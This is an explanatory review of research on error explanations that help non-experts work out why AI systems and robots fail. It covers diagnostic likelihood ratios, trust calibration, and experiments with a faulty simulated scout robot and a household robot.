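# Explanations that help non-experts find out why an AI system failed

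## What it means to find the cause of an AI failure

AI systems and robots often fail in front of people who did not build them. A homeowner or warehouse worker who sees a failure has to work out why it happened before anyone can fix it. Researchers study this problem in two fields, human-robot interaction and explainable AI, which tries to make the workings of AI systems understandable to people. Their experiments test whether an error explanation, a statement that a system gives after a failure to show why it happened, leads a non-expert to the right causal attribution. A non-expert is a person without training in AI, machine learning or robotics, and a causal attribution is a person's judgement about what caused the failure.

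Suppose Maria asks her home robot for the blue cup in the kitchen, and after a minute there it comes back with an empty gripper. From the sofa, Maria can't tell which of several possible causes is responsible. Perhaps she named the wrong cup, and the one she wants is green and there is no blue one in the house. Perhaps her cup is made of double-walled glass, and the manufacturer trained the robot on pictures without such cups. Jam may cover the camera lens, or a cereal box may hide the cup.

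The remedy depends on the cause. If Maria named the wrong cup, she only has to ask again. If the lens is dirty, she can wipe it, and if a cereal box is in the way, she can move it. But if the robot was never trained on double-walled glass, it needs new training data that only the manufacturer can supply, and until then Maria should fetch that cup herself.

If Maria mistakes jam on the lens for a gap in the robot's training, she will send the robot back and wait two weeks for someone to wipe it off. If she mistakes a gap in the training for a problem with her wording, she may spend all evening rephrasing her request. The manufacturer could also misjudge the cause and collect thousands of pictures of cups when the only problem is jam on one lens. Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018) note in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* that customer support becomes costly when users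 cannot tell a technical error from their own misuse or unrealistic expectations. Maria does not need to be certain of the cause, though. Wiping the lens takes a minute, so she should try it before a two-week return even if she thinks jam is unlikely.

### The kinds of cause

Maria's possibilities illustrate four kinds of cause. An instruction fault is a problem with what the user asked for, left out or demonstrated. A training flaw is a problem with what the system learned, including errors or gaps in its training data. In a sensor fault, a camera, microphone or other input device gives wrong data or none. The fourth kind of cause is in the surroundings, such as a cereal box that blocks the view when the request, the training and the camera are all fine.

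In the engineering terms that Honig and Oron-Gilad adopt, a failure is a departure from correct behaviour, an error is the system state that can lead to it, and a fault is whatever puts the system into that state. In their example, poor lighting causes an error in face recognition, which makes a robot fail. Finding the cause means working back to the fault, but Honig and Oron-Gilad cite research in which the link between symptom and cause was often unclear even to trained roboticists.

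The kinds of cause are not sharply distinct. A dark kitchen and a jam-covered lens can produce the same black picture, though the first is a problem with the surroundings and the second is a sensor fault. Maria needs to know which it is to decide whether to turn on the light or wipe the lens. Causes can also combine. If a cup is behind a box and the lens is also dirty, fixing only one problem will seem not to work.

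Research has covered some kinds of failure more than others. Honig and Oron-Gilad reviewed 52 studies of robot failure in 2018. Almost all of them used technical failures, and none focused on human error, which includes instruction faults.

### Noticing, naming, remedying, predicting

After a robot fails, a non-expert needs to be able to notice the failure, name its cause, choose a remedy and predict when the failure will happen again. Studies often merge these four abilities into one score.

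A failure is easy to notice when the robot's gripper is empty, but much harder when the robot brings the wrong object. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot arm meant to put a disposable water bottle in the bin. In one video the arm threw away a reusable thermos instead, and 42 per cent of participants counted this as a success. The researchers then added two clearer mistakes, with a stapler and a marker pen, to see how people judge an actual mistake. Viewers who count the thermos video as a success won't look for the cause of the failure, so an explanation can't help them find it.

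Users can fail to notice when an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on their behalf, has failed. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users rated written scenarios covering 23 kinds of failure. The failures they rated as more severe were also the ones they considered harder to notice. The survey collected opinions about scenarios and did not test whether anyone would have caught the failures. The real problem may be worse, since people cannot report failures they missed.

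A person can identify the cause of a failure without knowing how to fix it, or fix it without knowing the cause. Maria may understand that something hides the cup and not realise that she could steer the robot to another viewpoint. Or she may fix the problem by restarting the robot and wiping everything in reach, without learning why it failed. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) therefore used separate scores for identifying a failure's cause and identifying its solution when they tested explanations on a simulated household robot in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*.

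Knowing the correct cause of a failure should also help people predict what the AI will do next. With jam on its lens, the robot will also miss the keys and the newspaper, whereas a robot that never learned to recognize double-walled glass will find the keys but miss the next double-walled cup. But people can predict well for the wrong reasons. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people learn how a simulated AI sorted curves of measurements over time into two classes, with a highlighted stretch of each curve as the explanation. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more curves, a test called forward simulation. Some predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Their mental model, meaning their working idea of how the system operates and where it fails,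 was good enough for those 20 curves but would give wrong predictions wherever the wrong rule and the right one give different answers.

Causal attribution is also different from moral blame. Maria can accept that her words sent the robot to look for a nonexistent cup and not think she did anything wrong. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, measured the two on separate scales from 0 to 100. In one of their stories, a person tells an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts, and it does. Participants gave the AI 62.2 for causality and 47.4 for blame, and gave the person 82 and 86.7. A questionnaire item about who was "responsible" would mix these two judgements.

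### What developers and operators can change

A developer is someone who can inspect and change a system's code, data or training. An operator uses or supervises the system but can't change any of these. Maria is an operator. She can change only her request, the state of the lens, the arrangement of the kitchen and her decision to send the robot at all. An explanation is useful to her if she can learn from it which of these to change, or that none will help and she should call the manufacturer. A developer wants to know which part of the software failed, on what input, and which training examples or settings caused the failure.

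A good explanation for one of them can be useless to the other. Das and colleagues quote a diagnosis meant for experts, "localization mismatch with odometry", which means that the robot's estimate of its position disagrees with the distance its wheels have measured. A developer would know where to start, but Maria would learn nothing from it. She could act at once if told "The cup is behind something", while a developer would still have to ask why the robot did not look from another angle.

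According to *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), developers are the main users of explanation techniques, chiefly for debugging, and explanations for end users are less studied and less often deployed. Experts can switch vocabulary to some extent when asked. In *How experts explain motion planner output*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues questioned 29 specialists in motion planning, the software that computes how a robot should move from one position to another. When asked why a planner typically fails, the specialists mostly named features of the method, such as a badly set parameter or too little computing time. When asked which automatic explanations would be useful, they gave many that were close to an operator's language and concerned the problem itself, such as how close an object is or how cluttered the room is.

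In *What you need to know about a learning robot*, Beierling, Richter and colleagues (2023) collected explanations of a robot learning algorithm from nine experts. The experts knew they were writing for lay users, but nearly all their explanations contained concepts that they left unexplained and the lay readers did not understand. Beierling and colleagues propose explaining only the parts of a robot that a person needs to know about to use it, starting from what users already believe.

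*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) summarises the levels in IEEE P7001, an engineering standard on transparency that grades how much an end user can find out. Level 1 offers general information on how the system works, level 2 makes that information interactive, level 3 explains why the system acted as it did in a specific case, and level 4 covers "what if?" questions. A manual that describes the camera meets level 1, but Maria needs level 3 to find out why the robot missed the cup. Level 4 would give her a counterfactual explanation, which shows what would have to differ for the system to act otherwise. For example, the robot would have found the cup if the cereal box had been out of the way.

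### When an explanation is diagnostic

Suppose the robot comes back and announces, "I could not find the cup." The statement is true and easy to understand. It is also nearly useless, because the robot would have said it whichever of the four causes was at work. A likelihood ratio makes this exact:

P(explanation | cause A) / P(explanation | cause B)

The top term is the probability that the robot gives this explanation if cause A produced the failure, and the bottom term is the same probability for cause B. If the ratio is 1, the explanation doesn't help tell the two causes apart. The further the ratio is from 1, the more diagnostic the explanation is. The table gives invented probabilities for three messages. The columns don't have to add up to 1 because the robot may give more than one message after a failure.

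| Message | Wrong cup named | Cup never learned | Dirty lens | Cup behind a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I could not find the cup" | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "Something blocks the view of the shelf" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| "The camera image is black" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The message "I could not find the cup" is equally likely whether the lens is dirty or the cup is behind a box (0.95 in both cases). It is about 1.2 times as likely with a dirty lens as with a cup the robot never learned. "The camera image is black" is 60 times as likely with a dirty lens as with any other cause (0.60 against 0.01). The message about the blocked view is 14 times as likely with a cup behind a box as with a training flaw, but only 3.5 times as likely as with a dirty lens, since a smear can look like an obstacle.

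By Bayes' rule, the odds of a cause after an explanation equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. If Maria starts by giving each cause a probability of 25 per cent, "I could not find the cup" raises the probability of a dirty lens to 26 per cent, while "The camera image is black" raises it to 95 per cent. Even if she had thought dirty lenses were rare and started at 5 per cent, the black image would raise the probability to 76 per cent.

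Das and colleagues tested a contrast of this sort. Some participants read an action-based explanation, which gives only the failed action ("Robot could not find the object"). Others read a context-based explanation, which adds the cause ("because the object is hidden from view").

Whether an explanation is diagnostic depends on how the robot chooses its messages as well as on their wording, because that choice affects the probabilities in the table. If the software printed "the camera image is black" after every failed search, the ratio would drop to 1 and the message would mislead Maria three times out of four, given her equal starting odds. In their first experiment, Das and colleagues wrote the explanations by hand to match causes they already knew, so a context-based explanation never named the wrong cause. A robot in a real kitchen has to diagnose the failure itself before it can explain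 it.

### Comparing occasions, users and machines

Maria can also find things out without any explanation, by comparing cases. The psychologist Harold Kelley proposed in 1967 that people explain each other's behaviour this way, by looking for the cause that is present when the effect occurs and absent when it does not. McArthur (1972), in *The How and What of Why*, tested this covariation idea with sentences such as "John laughs at the comedian", each accompanied by three kinds of information. Consensus is whether other people also laugh at this comedian, distinctiveness is whether John laughs at hardly any other comedian, and consistency is whether he has laughed at this one before. According to Kelley's theory, if all three are high, the comedian is the cause. If hardly anyone else laughs, and John has always laughed at this comedian as he does at almost every other, the cause is John.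 Low consistency should make people look to the circumstances. All three kinds of information significantly affected which causes McArthur's participants, all Yale undergraduates, chose.

The same comparisons apply to the robot. If it misses the keys and the newspaper as well as the cup, while the neighbour's identical robot finds all of them, something is wrong with this one machine, and the lens is a good guess. If it fetched the same cup from the same shelf yesterday, the likely cause is something about today's circumstances, such as the cereal box. If it fails to bring Maria the cup but brings it when her son asks for "the green one", the problem was her request. A training flaw makes every robot with the same training fail with this kind of cup, every day and for every user.

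That last pattern could mislead Maria. Kelley's scheme would attribute the failure to the cup, and she might conclude that double-walled glass is simply hard to see. Ten robots of the same model provide almost no more evidence than one, because they share the same training. She would need a robot with different training to learn whether the cup or the model was to blame.

McArthur pointed out another limit. The participants received the comparisons on paper, so the experiment shows that people can use such information but not whether they would look for it. To make these comparisons herself, Maria would have to send the robot for the keys or borrow the neighbour's robot. An error explanation can save her this work by including the comparison, for instance that the robot has not found any object since breakfast.

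### How studies score people

Researchers need to know the cause of a failure to judge whether a participant has identified it, so they usually cause the failure themselves. They hide the object or disable the camera, then ask participants what happened. Accuracy is the share of failures for which a participant names the cause the researchers introduced. A score is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate guessing would be, which is 25 per cent if participants pick one of four causes. Picking from a list is also easier than Maria's task, because she has no list that includes the right answer.

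Many studies that let participants tick several causes use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the ticked causes that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct causes that the participant ticked. The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose the lens is dirty and the cup also stands behind a box. A participant who ticks both causes and "wrong cup named" has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.80. One who ticks only the lens has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, which gives an F1 of 0.67. *Semantic-Based Explainable AI* (2021), a later study of robot failures, used F1 for most failures but recall alone where several causes combined. Recall does not penalize wrong guesses, so a participant who ticked every box would score 1.

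Confidence is a separate measurement, because a person can be confident and wrong. In a study by Violette and colleagues, participants bet 2 dollars before each video on either the robot's success or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in that choice from 1 to 5. Counting the ratings for coin-toss bets as negative gives a scale from −5 to +5. This scale measures how strongly a person expects the robot to succeed next time, but not whether the person knows what would make it fail.

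Many studies also ask people how well they understood, but these self-ratings are a poor substitute for a test. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, self-ratings correlated with tested accuracy only in the group whose explanations were fully correct, so people given faulty explanations could not be relied on to report that they were lost. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found only a weak link between satisfaction and test performance, and its participants were satisfied with placebic explanations, which look like explanations but contain nothing useful. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) is more careful than most. It tests prediction accuracy, understanding of the model and the ability to spot its errors as three separate outcomes, and measures trust and satisfaction with a survey.

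In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one kind of explanation, and researchers compare groups. In a within-subjects design, the same people see every kind. This cancels out differences between individuals, but people carry over what they learn. Someone who has read that the camera image was black will suspect the camera next time, whatever the next message is. Das and colleagues compared separate groups and also measured each person's starting point. Participants diagnosed six failures without help and then twelve more, with explanations for everyone outside the comparison group. The result is the change in each person's F1 score. With 13 to 15 people in each group, a few unusual participants could still shift the averages. Carro and Lagnado combined the two designs by giving each person one version of the story and asking everyone to rate both the human and the AI.

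### Trust calibration

A failure also changes how much Maria relies on the robot afterwards. Trust calibration means matching a person's trust to the system's reliability, both overall and in each case. The idea comes from research on industrial automation, which aimed to help operators decide when to rely on their tools (*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, 2026). *From Process to Evidence* (2026) quotes Lee and See's classic definition of calibration: "the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capabilities".

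Suppose the robot gives Maria 100 pieces of advice in a year, such as "wipe the lens", and 80 of them are right. She follows 80, but picks them without any sense of which are right. On average she ends up here:

| | Maria follows it | Maria ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (80) | 64, appropriate | 16, under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong (20) | 16, over-reliance | 4, appropriate |

Her compliance, the share of the robot's recommendations that she follows, is 80 per cent, which matches the robot's reliability. She looks perfectly calibrated overall, but she can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones and follows 16 of the 20 wrong ones. If she had followed only the 80 right ones, her compliance would have been the same and she would have made no mistakes. Compliance alone therefore cannot show whether an explanation has helped.

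*Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures the two kinds of mistake. Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that a person switches to, and under-reliance is the share of right ones that a person does not switch to. Both count only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's, because agreeing with advice that matches one's first answer does not show reliance.

Trust ratings also do not show whether someone has found the cause of a failure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, and argue that measuring trust does not reveal whether people rely on a system appropriately. They found 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, but with no agreed set of metrics. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* adds that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate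 reliance as distinct but measure them in largely the same way, so a finding about "trust" may actually measure how often people took the advice.

How much Maria should trust the robot depends on why it failed. If there was jam on the lens, she should distrust everything the robot reports seeing until she has wiped it off, and then trust the robot as before. If the robot never learned to recognize double-walled glass, wiping the lens won't help, and she should fetch that one cup herself but keep sending the robot for the keys.

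## A scout robot with a broken camera

Maria can check her robot's lens for jam, but many sensor faults leave no outward sign, so a person has only the robot's messages and mistakes to go on. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016), Wang, Pynadath and Hill put people in this position in a simulated military mission. A robot and a human teammate search a foreign town building by building. The robot enters each building first, with a sensor for chemical and similar weapons, a camera to spot gunmen and a microphone to pick up suspicious conversations. It then reports the building as safe or dangerous, and the teammate decides whether to put on protective gear before going in.

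The gear takes 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. But a teammate who meets danger without it dies in the simulation, and the team has to search the whole town again. The teammate finds out on entering whether the robot was right.

One version of the robot is always right. The other has a camera that cannot detect gunmen, though its other sensors and its decision-making work. The only mistake it makes is calling a building safe when gunmen are inside.

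### How the robot combines its readings

The robot's software is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when some facts are hidden. The hidden fact here is whether a building is dangerous. The model includes how often each sensor gives each reading in dangerous buildings and in safe ones. The robot uses the readings to compute a probability of danger, called its belief. It then chooses the announcement with the best expected result, weighing the teammate's health against the time lost to the gear.

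Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose danger and safety are equally likely before the scan, so the odds of danger are 1 to 1, and the chemical sensor finds nothing that changes them. The camera shows no gunmen. In the robot's model, this reading is a tenth as likely in a dangerous building as in a safe one, so it multiplies the odds of danger by 0.1. The microphone picks up a suspicious conversation, which the model treats as five times as likely in a dangerous building:

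odds of danger = 1 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

probability of danger = 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 33%

If the robot calls a building safe whenever danger is less likely than not, it will report this one as safe, with 67 per cent confidence. The weights 0.1 and 5 are likelihood ratios, like those for the messages from Maria's robot. Multiplying them assumes that the sensors err independently.

But this camera reports no gunmen whether or not there are any, so its reading carries no information and should have a weight of 1. The odds of danger are then 5 to 1, a probability of 83 per cent, and the teammate should put on the gear. The robot's arithmetic was correct, but its model treats the broken camera as a working one.

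The robot's explanations come from the same model. Wang and colleagues wrote sentence templates for the model's different parts, and the software fills them in. The number in "I am 67% confident about this assessment" comes from the robot's belief, and the sentences about what each sensor detected come from the readings. These explanations accurately describe how the robot reached its decision, so they repeat any mistake in the model. The robot cannot report that its camera is broken, because nothing in the model represents a broken camera.

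### What the confidence figure hides

A figure of 67 per cent gives the teammate reason to be careful, but it doesn't show where the doubt comes from. Suppose the camera was working and the microphone had wrongly registered harmless chatter as a plot. The robot would have the same two readings and give the same figure, so the figure can't help anyone tell which sensor is broken.

With a list of readings, the teammate would learn that the camera detected no gunmen and that the microphone picked up a suspicious conversation. Unlike a context-based explanation, the list doesn't name the cause, but it shows which sensor readings conflict. If the teammate then walks in and meets a gunman, the camera was wrong. After this happens in several buildings, a broken camera is a much more likely explanation than bad luck. Someone who sees only confidence figures can learn from the same buildings that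 mistakes are more common when confidence is low, which is useful but would be equally true if another sensor were broken.

Knowing *when* to distrust a robot is therefore different from knowing *why* it fails, and the difference matters most when the warning signs are missing. Suppose the gunmen are chatting about football, and the microphone reading has a weight of 0.5. The odds of danger fall to 0.05, and the robot reports that it is 95 per cent confident the building is safe. A teammate who has learned to distrust low confidence figures will walk in unprotected. A teammate who knows the camera is broken will ignore its reading, get odds of 0.5, or a 33 per cent chance of danger, and probably put on the gear.

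### What happened in the experiment

Wang and colleagues recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and analysed the data of 140 who gave complete answers. Each person worked with one robot for three missions of eight buildings. The robot was either reliable or faulty, and it gave its decision alone, its decision with a confidence figure, or its decision with the readings of all three sensors. After each mission, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the robot's ability and how well they understood its decision-making. These are the averages for the faulty robot:

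| | Confidence figure | Sensor readings | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 91.9% | 87.0% | 71.9% |
| Successful missions | 97.1% | 93.7% | 52.2% |
| Compliance | 84.6% | 81.5% | 74.2% |
| Trust in the robot's ability | 6.15 | 6.07 | 4.31 |
| Felt understanding | 5.51 | 5.71 | 3.66 |

Both explanations led to significantly better results than no explanation on every measure except compliance. The two explanations did not differ significantly on any measure.

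The faulty robot's advice was wrong 16.7 per cent of the time, so a teammate with perfect judgement would have followed about 83 per cent of it. Participants with either explanation came close to that figure, and those with neither fell short. If each group received the same share of wrong advice, the averages for compliance and correct decisions can be combined to estimate how often people followed wrong advice and rejected right advice. Out of every 100 recommendations, participants without an explanation followed more than half of the 17 or so wrong ones and rejected about 19 of the right ones. Those with confidence figures followed about 5 wrong ones and rejected about 3 right ones.

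For the reliable robot, explanations made no significant difference to any measure. Participants followed between 87.8 and 93.4 per cent of its advice, although all of it was right. Wang and colleagues suggest that people had no reason to study the explanations of a robot that never made a mistake. However, 94.7 per cent of missions succeeded when the robot gave confidence figures, compared with 77.4 per cent when it gave no explanation. The groups had only 18 to 31 people each, so the experiment could have missed a real effect.

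A fuller account of the experiment, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), reveals two weaknesses in the comparison. The participants without explanations came from the first round of the study, while those given confidence figures or three sensor readings came from the second. Everyone who dropped out had been in a group with explanations, so the people who remained in those groups may have been unusually patient. The dropouts can't account for the whole benefit, though. Each group in the second round began with 25 people, and at least 18 remained. Even if the rest had failed every mission, both groups with explanations would have succeeded in about two thirds of their missions or more, compared with 52.2 per cent for the group without.

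### Useful without being diagnostic

The confidence figure helped people decide at least as well as the sensor readings did, and people felt they understood the robot about equally well with either. But nobody could have learned from the confidence figure that the camera was at fault. This concerned Wang and colleagues, who point out that such figures won't help a teammate diagnose or repair the robot.

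The two explanations did equally well partly because the same gear protected people against both gunmen and chemicals, so they only had to know that something might be wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest a harder version of the task in which people choose between a chemical suit and body armour. A confidence figure would be much less useful there, since it doesn't show which danger the robot may have missed.

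The first round of the study included an explanation that pointed towards the fault but didn't help people act. The robot listed the readings of its chemical sensor and camera but not those of its microphone. With the faulty robot, participants made 74.0 per cent correct decisions and succeeded in only 43.0 per cent of missions, which was no better than with no explanation. Wang and colleagues explain that even people who knew the camera was failing could not tell what to do when it reported no gunmen, because there might still be some. Without the microphone reading, the only safe policy was to wear the gear every time.

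Participants who were told what two of the faulty robot's sensors had detected rated their understanding of its decision-making at 4.46, significantly lower than the 5.51 from people who saw only a confidence figure. They may have been rating how useful the message was. The researchers did not test participants' understanding by asking them to name the broken part.

*My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reports that the survey had separate items about confidence in the camera, the microphone and the chemical sensor. Someone who had found the fault should have rated the camera lower than the other two. But the items were part of a single average score for the robot's ability, which hides that difference.

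### Why people trusted the faulty robot

People given either explanation trusted the faulty robot almost as much as others trusted the perfect one. This looks like poorly calibrated trust, and Dzindolet and colleagues had earlier found that an explanation could raise trust in an unreliable system. Wang and colleagues argue that their case is different because their explanations helped people judge when to follow the robot. A robot that misses gunmen is a better teammate if it gives a usable warning.

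A later analysis by Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations* (2017), gives this argument some support. It covered 105 people who had worked with the faulty robot, including those who saw only two sensor readings. The researchers correlated people's trust after each mission with how often they had followed the robot and how often they had decided correctly. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

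| Correlation with trust | Mission 1 | Mission 2 | Mission 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | −0.008 | 0.244 | 0.275 |
| Own correct decisions | 0.256 | 0.345 | 0.538 |

People who ignored the robot when it made a mistake and followed its next, correct recommendation reported the most trust in it. People who followed it both times reported significantly less. Wang and colleagues conclude that trust may depend more on understanding when the robot is right than on believing that it is right.

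However, this does not prove that people understood the robot, because the analysis pooled people who had received different explanations. Those given confidence figures or three readings made better decisions and also trusted the robot more. That would produce a correlation between trust and good decisions even if trust were unrelated to how well each person understood the robot.

People may also simply think better of a robot after a success. Gurney and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 data, in which the robot's readings and recommendations followed a fixed script. After allowing for the version of the robot and how often each person followed it, they found that people who made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent, even though it had treated them no better than anyone else. The rating rose by about 0.13 points on the 7-point scale for each additional correct choice out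 of 24. The same bias could affect ratings of ability, but only 78 people completed that measure, too few for a firm answer.

Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, found that a questionnaire about trust in other people did not predict compliance in the 2016 data, but people's first decision did. Those who followed the robot's first recommendation followed about 9 percentage points more of the later recommendations than those who did not.

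### Asking people what is broken

The group later tested diagnosis directly. In *Is It My Looks?* (2018), Wang, Pynadath and colleagues had 61 students at a US military school complete eight missions, each covering 15 buildings with a new robot. Every robot gave wrong advice about three buildings. Half of the robots gave confidence figures and half gave no explanation. After each mission, the students had to name the components that needed repair, and scored 1 or 0 for their answer.

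The students scored 0.414 on average at finding the robot's fault when it gave no explanation, and only 0.275 when it gave confidence figures. The figures seemed to help on every other measure. Correct decisions rose from 69 to 85.1 per cent, the students' trust in the robot from 2.99 to 5.07, and their sense of understanding it from 2.75 to 3.65.

The students could look for the fault without any explanation by comparing the robot's successes and failures, much as McArthur's participants compared cases. In the second mission, for example, the robot detected the one chemical threat but missed all three gunmen, which suggests a problem with the camera. Wang and colleagues suggest that students without confidence figures had to work out what was wrong to make decisions, whereas the others could follow the figures without thinking about where they came from. This is plausible, but the study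 did not test it.

*Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams* (Pynadath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) shows that the robot's confidence figures took little thought to use. In the second mission, the robot was 96 or 97 per cent confident whenever it correctly called a building safe, 86 per cent confident in its correct warning about chemicals, and 63 per cent confident each time it missed a gunman. Anyone who ignored the robot below 80 per cent confidence and followed it otherwise made every decision correctly. Students did this in 108 missions with confidence figures, and no student completed a perfect mission without them.

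The time penalties in the game favoured the same rule. Using the gear took 40 seconds in total, and an injury added three minutes. If a robot is 63 per cent confident that a building is safe, the 37 per cent chance of danger means an expected loss of 67 seconds, so wearing the gear is worthwhile. At 96 per cent confidence, the expected loss is only about 7 seconds. A student could work all of this out correctly without knowing that the robot had a camera.

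Compliance fell from 89.3 to 78.9 per cent with confidence figures, close to the 80 per cent of advice that was right. In the 2016 experiment, it was higher with explanations than without. The rules may account for some of this difference. In 2016, a team that missed a gunman had to search the whole town again, which gave people a strong reason to wear the gear just in case. The students in the later experiment had ten minutes for 15 buildings, and wearing the gear in every one would have used up all their time.

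The diagnosis scores need some caution because two papers on the study describe the fault differently. Wang and colleagues list the "audio/video processing units" as faulty, but Pynadath and colleagues describe a faulty camera and a perfectly accurate microphone. If students also had to name the audio unit, some who correctly suspected the camera may have scored 0. This could explain why scores were low overall, but not why they were lower when the robot gave confidence figures. The study also didn't test a robot that listed its sensor readings, so it doesn't show whether such a list would have helped students find the fault.

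Researchers also can't easily infer understanding from what people do. Pynadath and colleagues tried to predict each student's survey answers from those of students who had made similar decisions. When the statement was that the robot was capable of performing its tasks, this method predicted better than using everyone's answers for 83.6 per cent of students. For "I understand how the robot makes its decisions", it did so for only 68.2 per cent. Students who behaved alike often differed in how well they thought they understood the robot. The repair question showed that even those who felt they understood it could be wrong about what was broken.

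## Household and inspection robots that stop mid-task

Household robots often fail by stopping mid-task, and someone has to work out what went wrong before they can carry on. Das and colleagues studied this situation in their 2021 experiments with a simulated Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm and a camera in its head. Its task was to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from the dining table to the kitchen counter.

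The robot works in seven steps. It drives to the table, picks out the objects in its camera image, recognizes the one it wants, finds a possible grip, closes its gripper, lifts the object and puts it down. The software detects a failure when one of these steps goes wrong, but that doesn't settle the cause. Das and colleagues laid out the possibilities in a fault tree, a diagram that branches from each failure to its causes:

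| Failure | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| The arm can't get to the object | The object is too far away, or too close to other objects |
| The robot can't detect the object | The object isn't there, or something hides it |
| The robot can't drive to the object | The robot has lost track of its position, or its motors malfunction |

They call a fault external if a person can see it in the surroundings, and internal if not. A lost robot and one with bad motors may look the same, standing in the middle of the kitchen, but anyone can see a carton at the far end of the table. An earlier version of the work, *Explainable AI for System Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2020), treats the two navigation causes as faults in the robot's components and the other four as changes in the surroundings. None of the six causes is a training flaw, and only the missing object could result from an instruction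 fault, so the experiments cover a small part of what can go wrong.

### Five groups, four kinds of message

One group of participants got no explanation, and each of the other four got a different kind of message. This is what they read when something hid the object:

| Group | Message |
|---|---|
| No explanation | None |
| Action-based | "Robot could not find the object." |
| Context-based | The same, plus "because the object is hidden from view" |
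| Action-based with history | "The robot finished scanning objects at its current location", but it "could not find the desired object" |
| Context-based with history | The same, plus "because the desired object is hidden from view" |

The action-based message narrows six possible causes to two, a hidden object or a missing one. The history doesn't narrow them further in this example because the robot would have finished scanning in either case, so only the context shows whether the object is hidden or missing.

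Das and colleagues recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They dropped 10 who correctly diagnosed all six failures in the first round without help, assuming that these people weren't novices. That assumption is debatable, since a careful layperson can also see that a carton is out of reach. The exclusions left 13 to 15 people in each group. Everyone began by watching three successful runs. For each failure, they then saw a short animation and three views of the final scene, and had to give a cause and a remedy. In the second round, four of the groups received explanations and everyone learned their score after each failure, so people could find out by trial and error what an explanation meant.

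### Naming the cause and choosing the remedy

People who read the context improved more at naming the cause than people who read only the failed action or no explanation. They also improved more at choosing the remedy than people who read no explanation, but Das and colleagues report no significant advantage over reading the action alone.

They also credit the history of past actions, but the evidence for this is weaker. The significant differences they report are between people who got the history and people who got no explanation. Half of the groups that got the history also got the context, so the context could account for much of the benefit.

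The message with both context and history worked best overall. The table shows where it led to a significantly larger improvement. Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the messages had made no difference.

| | Internal faults | External faults |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the cause | Better than no explanation (p = 0.002) | Better than no explanation (p = 0.027) and than the action alone (p = 0.017) |
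| Choosing the remedy | Better than no explanation (p = 0.044) | No significant difference |

Das and colleagues conclude that the full message is especially valuable for internal faults. This makes sense, because a person who can see the cereal box in front of the milk hardly needs to be told what to move. But they analysed the two kinds of fault separately and did not test whether the benefit was larger for one of them. In groups this small, a p-value of 0.044 for one kind and a result that narrowly missed significance for the other could easily be due to chance.

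The 2020 version gives stronger evidence that context helps people choose a remedy. Its 45 participants were split into three groups, and those who read the context chose the right remedy significantly more often than those who read only the failed action or no explanation. Das and colleagues also asked how confident people were in identifying the failed action. Any explanation raised that confidence, even the one that gave only the failed action, though its readers chose worse remedies than people who read the context.

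### Explanations that software writes

People wrote the messages in the first experiment. For their second study in 2021, Das and colleagues trained a neural network to write the full message from the robot's own data, such as the names of nearby objects, the distance to the target and the status of each step. They used 60 simulated runs in the kitchen for training, then tested the network on explaining 12 failures in an office that was not in the training data.

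The ten trained networks produced exactly the right sentence 81.81 per cent of the time on average. They often confused objects that were too far away with objects too close to others, and they sometimes described a hidden object as too far away. A person who believed that explanation would push the milk closer to the robot and leave the cereal box in front of the milk.

The researchers recruited 45 new people and kept 41. Those who read the network's messages improved significantly more at naming the cause than those who got no explanation, and about as much as those who read handwritten messages. For remedies, the handwritten messages had a significant advantage over no explanation (p = 0.038), but the network's advantage just missed significance (p = 0.060).

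Das and colleagues conclude that the generated messages are as effective as the handwritten ones. That conclusion is too strong, because a comparison between groups of 12 to 15 people could miss a sizeable difference. They also chose the best of their ten networks by its performance on the same 12 office failures that participants then saw, which makes it look better than it would on new failures. The office was only partly new, since every object and place in it had a counterpart in the kitchen and the six causes of failure were the same.

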